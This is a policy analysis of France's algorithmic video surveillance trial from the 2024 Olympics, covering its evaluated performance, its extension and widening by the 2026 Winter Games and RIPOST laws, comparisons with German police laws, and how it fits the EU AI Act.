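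This affects how to read the results. An evaluator would want to know two proportions:

- precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts;
- recall = correct alerts ÷ all events that really occurred.

Precision falls when the software raises false alerts, and recall falls when it misses events. The users could estimate precision by checking alerts, although they did not always agree on which were false. For example, an alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks is technically correct but wastes the operator's time. Measuring recall requires someone to watch the same footage and note what the software missed, which the users rarely did. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to test the software by staging intrusions and abandoning objects.

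| Event | Committee's view of performance | Results and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a prohibited or sensitive area | Broadly satisfactory | SNCF set this up 109 times for the Olympics; it detected people crossing the tracks. Shadows and reflections caused false alerts |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | A single step the wrong way could trigger an alert |
| Excessive density of people | Broadly satisfactory | SNCF reported 100% precision at the Olympics, with five gatherings detected at station entrances; no alerts at the Cannes film festival |
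| Crowd movement | Uncertain | RATP: none at the Olympics, one before; SNCF: two; Cannes festival: none |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | SNCF set this up 161 times for the Olympics; the software could mistake equipment for luggage |
| Weapon | Uneven | SNCF and RATP did not use this function |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | The Paris police abandoned it after initial tests |
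| Outbreak of fire | Very unsatisfactory | SNCF and RATP did not use this function |

The good figure for density is less impressive because operators often set the threshold high, for example at more than ten people packed more tightly than five per square metre, to avoid disturbing staff with false alerts. When crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up for density was in a position to detect it. The trial barely tested the detection of crowd movements, the function that supporters had stressed most. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. The committee lists crowd movement among the satisfactory functions in one paragraph but soon afterwards calls the results uncertain, which fits the numbers better.

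The best evidence of usefulness is for intrusion detection. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue, police used the software to monitor a closed area on the far bank of the river. During a visit by the committee, it detected two police patrols, and a check made at the committee's request confirmed that no others had passed that day. Moving branches, animals and insects also triggered many false alerts. Even so, the software can spare someone the tedious job of watching an empty riverbank, and it analyses few passers-by there.

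The software proved less useful during the Games than at ordinary events, which is the most telling finding for the wider argument about necessity. So many police, soldiers, stewards and volunteers were present that the authorities preferred to rely on them. This supports Technopolice's claim that the Games could do without AVS, though it does not show that a football match or Christmas market could, since no city can repeat the Olympic deployment every weekend. Even so, a shortage of staff only makes AVS convenient, which falls short of absolute necessity.

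The committee found that the software had limited but real operational value and led to very few interventions. It also concluded that the trial, as run, had not infringed civil liberties. The Sénat reported that all four users praised the technology, but it found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system. The Assemblée nationale also considered it too early to judge. Under an absolute necessity test, the state has to prove its case, so this uncertainty counts against it. The Constitutional Council, however, had asked only that Parliament take effectiveness into account, and it set no minimum.

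## Two warnings tested: permanence and a European precedent

Opponents of the AVS trial predicted in 2023 that it would outlast the Games. The trial ended on 31 March 2025, as the law required, but Parliament revived it a year later. In the summer of 2026, Parliament extended it to the end of 2030 and widened it beyond events. The evidence for the opponents' other prediction, that France would set an example for the rest of Europe, is much weaker.

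### Why opponents expected the trial to last

Technopolice based its prediction on previous Olympics, such as Tokyo's, and on earlier French powers that had begun as temporary measures. The French examples were more comparable. Parliament authorised the intelligence services' "black boxes" in 2015 as a trial due to end in 2018. It extended the trial twice, then made the black boxes permanent in a July 2021 law. That law also made permanent several counter-terrorism powers that Parliament had adopted for three years in 2017 to replace the state of emergency.

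These precedents made the warning plausible, but they could not show how likely a measure was to survive, because Technopolice had picked ones that survived and had not counted the trials that France let lapse.

The government's side had never promised that AVS would end with the trial. Darmanin, the interior minister, and Vuilletet, the rapporteur, both left the choice to Parliament, and Vuilletet said it should depend on conclusive results. The evaluation was inconclusive, so by that standard the case for keeping AVS was weak in early 2025.

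### The failed extension and the 2030 Winter Games

Parliament put an extension of AVS to 2027 into a law on transport security, which the Constitutional Council reviewed in decision 2025-878 DC of 24 April 2025. French deputies and senators may amend a bill at first reading only if the amendment has at least an indirect link with the original text. The Council found no such link and struck out the extension, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another law. The ruling was procedural and did not make AVS any less lawful in principle.

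It did have a practical effect, because the original trial had already ended and Parliament did not provide a new legal basis until the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale in 2026 gives the dates of the trial's end and the new law. For almost a year, police and transport operators had no authority under the Olympics law to run the software.

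The 2026 Games law renewed the trial on the same terms until 31 December 2027. The rapporteur on its security provisions told the Assemblée nationale that the services had run out of time in 2024, citing AVS as one of two examples. That is a fair reason for a second trial, since the first had barely tested the detection of crowd movements. She also pointed out that the new trial would end more than two years before the Games that were supposed to justify it. The services would still need another law to use the software in 2030, although supporters could argue that they needed to practise well in advance.

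The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which had opposed the 2023 law alongside La Quadrature du Net, objected again in *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025). It argued that nobody had defined "suspicious behaviour", so the companies would decide what it meant. This overlooks the 2023 decree, which lists the events that the software may detect. The league's criticism of the public notices was stronger. The evaluation committee had found them hard to spot, especially on public transport, and a renewal on the same terms did not fix this.

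The bill also required the government to give Parliament a new evaluation by 30 September 2027. Parliament extended the trial again more than a year before the evaluation was due.

### The RIPOST law

The next extension came in a public order law known as RIPOST, which also covers illegal raves, drugs and misuse of nitrous oxide. The Sénat (2026) debated the law's AVS article on 20 May 2026, two months after the Winter Games law. The article's title referred to "prolonging" and "widening" the experiment. The services had probably gathered few results from the second trial by the time of the debate.

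In June the Assembly's law committee adopted a Socialist amendment to delete the article. *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026) based its case on the evaluations of the first trial. Its signatories included Roger Vicot, who had proposed the strict rewrite of Article 7 in 2023, and Sacha Houlié, who had chaired the law committee that year and defended AVS against nearly every objection. Houlié had since left the presidential party and joined the Socialist group.

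The government then proposed an amendment to restore the article in the full Assembly. The Socialists tried to keep 2027 as the end date with a sub-amendment, arguing that the results of the trial were now known. The Assemblée nationale published both texts. The version put to the Assembly on 21 July set the end date at 2030.

| Law | End date of the trial | Where the authorities may use AVS | Outcome |
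|---|---|---|---|
| Olympics law, May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | Exposed events, their surroundings and transport | Expired |
| Transport security law, 2025 | 2027 | As before | Constitutional Council struck out the extension |
| Winter Games law, March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | As before | RIPOST replaced the end date |
| RIPOST law, summer 2026 | 31 December 2030 | Also exposed buildings and public places, with their surroundings | In force |

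The wider scope matters more than the extra three years. The 2023 law allowed the software to be used only to protect an event. The July text, published with the record of the sitting (Assemblée nationale, 2026), allows it to be used to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. It covers events as well as buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to those risks, either permanently because of what they are or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister lists these buildings and places by ministerial order.

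The text also changes how long a prefect's authorisation can last:

- for an event, one month, renewable as before;
- for a place exposed because of exceptional circumstances, as long as these are likely to last, up to three months at a time, renewable;
- for a permanently exposed place, as long as the permit for the camera system itself;
- for cameras on drones and other aircraft, as long as the permit for the flight cameras.

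French camera permits last five years and are renewable, according to an Assemblée nationale report on a separate bill about shops. A prefect could therefore authorise AVS at a permanently exposed station or museum until the end of the trial, without reconsidering it every month. However, La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which describes the law as finally adopted, mentions only the renewable three-month authorisations, so the longer ones may have been dropped. The association calls even the three-month version "quasi-permanent" because a prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

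One change in the July text favours the opponents by requiring the prefect to suspend an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold. Parliament wrote most of the Constitutional Council's 2023 reservation into the law, but chose suspension instead of termination. It also left the 2023 ban on facial recognition and biometric identification unchanged.

The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August in decision 2026-915 DC, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported, but struck out several provisions. One would have let police officers work under pseudonyms, and the Council found its scope too vague, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The AVS article remained in the law as Article 50 and appears not to have changed by early December 2026.

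### How far the prediction came true

Apart from the gap of almost a year, Technopolice was right that AVS would outlast 2025. The first trial was to end 22 months after the law's promulgation, and the current end date is more than seven and a half years after it. Each successful extension kept the words "à titre expérimental", although the second also greatly enlarged the experiment. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale in 2026 made the same point, that the authorities had presented AVS as exceptional and now meant it to last. The amendment was meant at least to keep the software away from demonstrations and other political or trade union gatherings. The July version of the AVS article contains no such exclusion.

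Supporters can still say that AVS is not permanent. French constitutional law lets Parliament experiment for a limited purpose and a limited time, and under Article 50 the authority to use the software will expire on 31 December 2030 unless Parliament extends it. The end dates have also forced the government to argue its case again, and it lost once before the Constitutional Council and once in committee. Opponents would not have had those opportunities if the 2023 law had been permanent.

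Another trial is also scientifically reasonable, because a test at ordinary sites could answer questions that the heavily policed Games could not. But a good test would have to count the events that the software misses, and the RIPOST article does not require this. The article changes 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph on the evaluation, which seems to give the government three more years to report.

Parliament extended the trial after inconclusive results and enlarged it before the next evaluation was due, which is hard to reconcile with Vuilletet's test of conclusive results. As long as the law calls AVS an experiment, Parliament can arguably put off the review of effectiveness that the Constitutional Council expects before AVS becomes permanent. La Quadrature du Net calls this a "strategy of small steps". Parliament did take those steps, though the votes alone cannot prove the plan that the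 phrase implies.

How widely AVS will be used under the new law depends on decisions that the government had not yet announced in September. La Quadrature du Net pointed out that nobody knew which buildings would be on the minister's list, which companies would supply the software, or whether the evaluation committee would continue. It expected a broad list because prefects had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. The 2023 law expressly covered events made risky by the size of the crowd, so these examples are less damning than the association suggests, but they do show that the risk test excludes few large events. If the test is read similarly for buildings, it would cover most big stations and shopping centres.

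Supporters of AVS in shops had less success. Paul Midy, a deputy from the presidential camp, proposed an amendment to the RIPOST bill that would have allowed a trial until the end of 2027 in shops, supermarkets and shopping centres particularly exposed to theft. Software would have looked for signs of theft in live footage. The joint committee of deputies and senators removed the amendment, but the setback may be temporary, because the Assemblée nationale has also adopted a separate bill with much the same content. La Quadrature du Net says that bill has stalled. It adds that many shops use such software anyway, although the Council of State and the CNIL have found it illegal.

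French police can use facial recognition to identify a suspect after the fact, by comparing the suspect's photograph with those in the national criminal records file. The rules for this are in the code of criminal procedure and predate the Olympics law. That law does not authorize police facial recognition, and AVS under Article 10 may not identify anyone. Wider police use of facial recognition would therefore not show that the AVS trial had become permanent.

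### Was France first?

On 23 March 2023, the day the Assembly approved Article 7 at first reading, La Quadrature du Net said that France was the first country in Europe to legalise biometric surveillance. Whether AVS is biometric remains disputed. France may also not have been the first, because a German state had legalised a form of AVS more than five years earlier.

In November 2017 Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, changed its police law to let officers analyse footage from certain public cameras automatically. The law restricts the analysis to patterns of behaviour that suggest a criminal offence. Police in Mannheim began a trial in December 2018 with software from the Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute in Karlsruhe. The researchers wanted the software to recognise movements such as hitting and kicking, then alert an officer, who would look at the images and decide what to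 do. This counts as AVS, with the same division of labour between software and operator as in France.

The German law is more ambitious than the French one in one way, because a program that looks for an assault has to interpret what people are doing to each other, while most events on the French list concern a crowd, an object or a place. But the Mannheim trial was far smaller, covering selected streets and squares in one city. German states largely make their own police law, so Baden-Württemberg could not have legalised AVS for the whole country.

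France therefore seems to have been the first EU member state to authorise AVS by a national law. The campaign's headline claim was broader, and would have been easier to defend had opponents specified "national". The narrower claim is still significant because the French law covered every region and both the national police and the main transport operators.

### Event detection under the AI Act

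The open letter had warned of a possible conflict with the AI Act. The EU adopted the final text in 2024, as Regulation 2024/1689, without a ban on event detection.

The EU AI Act's best-known prohibition concerns "real-time remote biometric identification" by police in public places. A system performs identification only if it compares a person's biometric data with a reference database to establish who the person is. Software that counts people on a platform or detects a suitcase does not do this. The Act's other relevant rules are also poorly suited to event detection.

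| Rule in the AI Act | What it covers | Application to the French trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, Article 5(1)(h) | Real-time remote biometric identification by police in public, with exceptions | Does not apply: the software compares nobody with a database |
| Prohibition, Article 5(1)(d) | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Does not apply: an alert names an event and assesses no individual |
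| Prohibition, Article 5(1)(g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions and similar traits | Does not apply to the listed events |
| High-risk, Annex III, point 1 | Permitted remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition | Would apply if the software inferred emotions or intentions from biometric data |
| High-risk, Annex III, point 6 | Specified police uses, such as assessing evidence or profiling people in investigations | Does not mention the detection of events in public places |

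The opponents' best argument comes from the entry on emotion recognition. The regulation defines such a system as one that infers emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data also does not require unique identification, a condition that had caused much trouble in the French debate. A program that used someone's gait to predict an attack could therefore be high-risk even if it never identified them. But the regulation's preamble excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, and provides that "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of EU data protection law. A system that raises an alert when someone crosses a railway track also responds to their location, regardless of their intentions.

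Most of the French trial thus falls outside both the AI Act's prohibitions and its high-risk category. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, logs and human oversight, but not systems for ordinary event detection. The French law does require these safeguards, or close equivalents, in the trial. It is also stricter on facial recognition, which it forbids in the trial, while the AI Act lets member states authorise police to use it in real time for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

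The warning of a conflict was still reasonable in March 2023, when nobody knew how the negotiations would end. Members of the European Parliament wanted a much broader ban on biometric identification and later voted for one, before national governments secured exceptions for the police. Even Parliament's version would have restricted facial recognition more clearly than crowd counting. The campaign's data protection case does not depend on the AI Act, and no court has settled it.

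### Did other countries copy France?

No known law or official document from another EU country cites the French law as its model. Several governments have expanded police video analysis since 2023, but the timing alone does not show that they copied France, and the clearest examples have other origins.

Hamburg's police began testing behaviour recognition on a square near the main station in July 2023, two months after France promulgated its law, but they used the Fraunhofer system already in use in Mannheim. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow automated analysis of footage from public cameras. It also permitted real-time facial recognition in some searches for people, whereas the French law banned facial recognition. Both cases look less like imitation of France than a continuation of German developments that began before the French bill existed.

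Hungary is sometimes mentioned in the same debate. In 2025 it banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. This alarmed many of the organisations that had opposed the French law, but Article 10 of that law prohibits identifying individuals.

France may have influenced other countries in ways that are hard to detect because they leave little trace in legislation, for instance through companies that advertise their work at the Olympics or through contacts between police forces. But the campaign did not claim that this would be the only kind of influence, and three and a half years after the law passed, those who predicted that other states would follow France have no documented case.

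Within France, the Olympics law has been a model for later proposals. Midy's shop amendment repeats its central formula almost word for word, allowing algorithms to analyse camera images to detect "predetermined events" in real time, as an experiment and for a single purpose. The July version of the RIPOST bill, as the Assemblée nationale published it, also contains a five-year trial of cameras on motorway maintenance vehicles. Software may analyse the speed and path of approaching traffic and warn staff and drivers of danger, but it may not recognise faces or link the images automatically to other personal data. The bill uses a legal formula similar to the Olympics law's, though this use is far less contentious than watching crowds.
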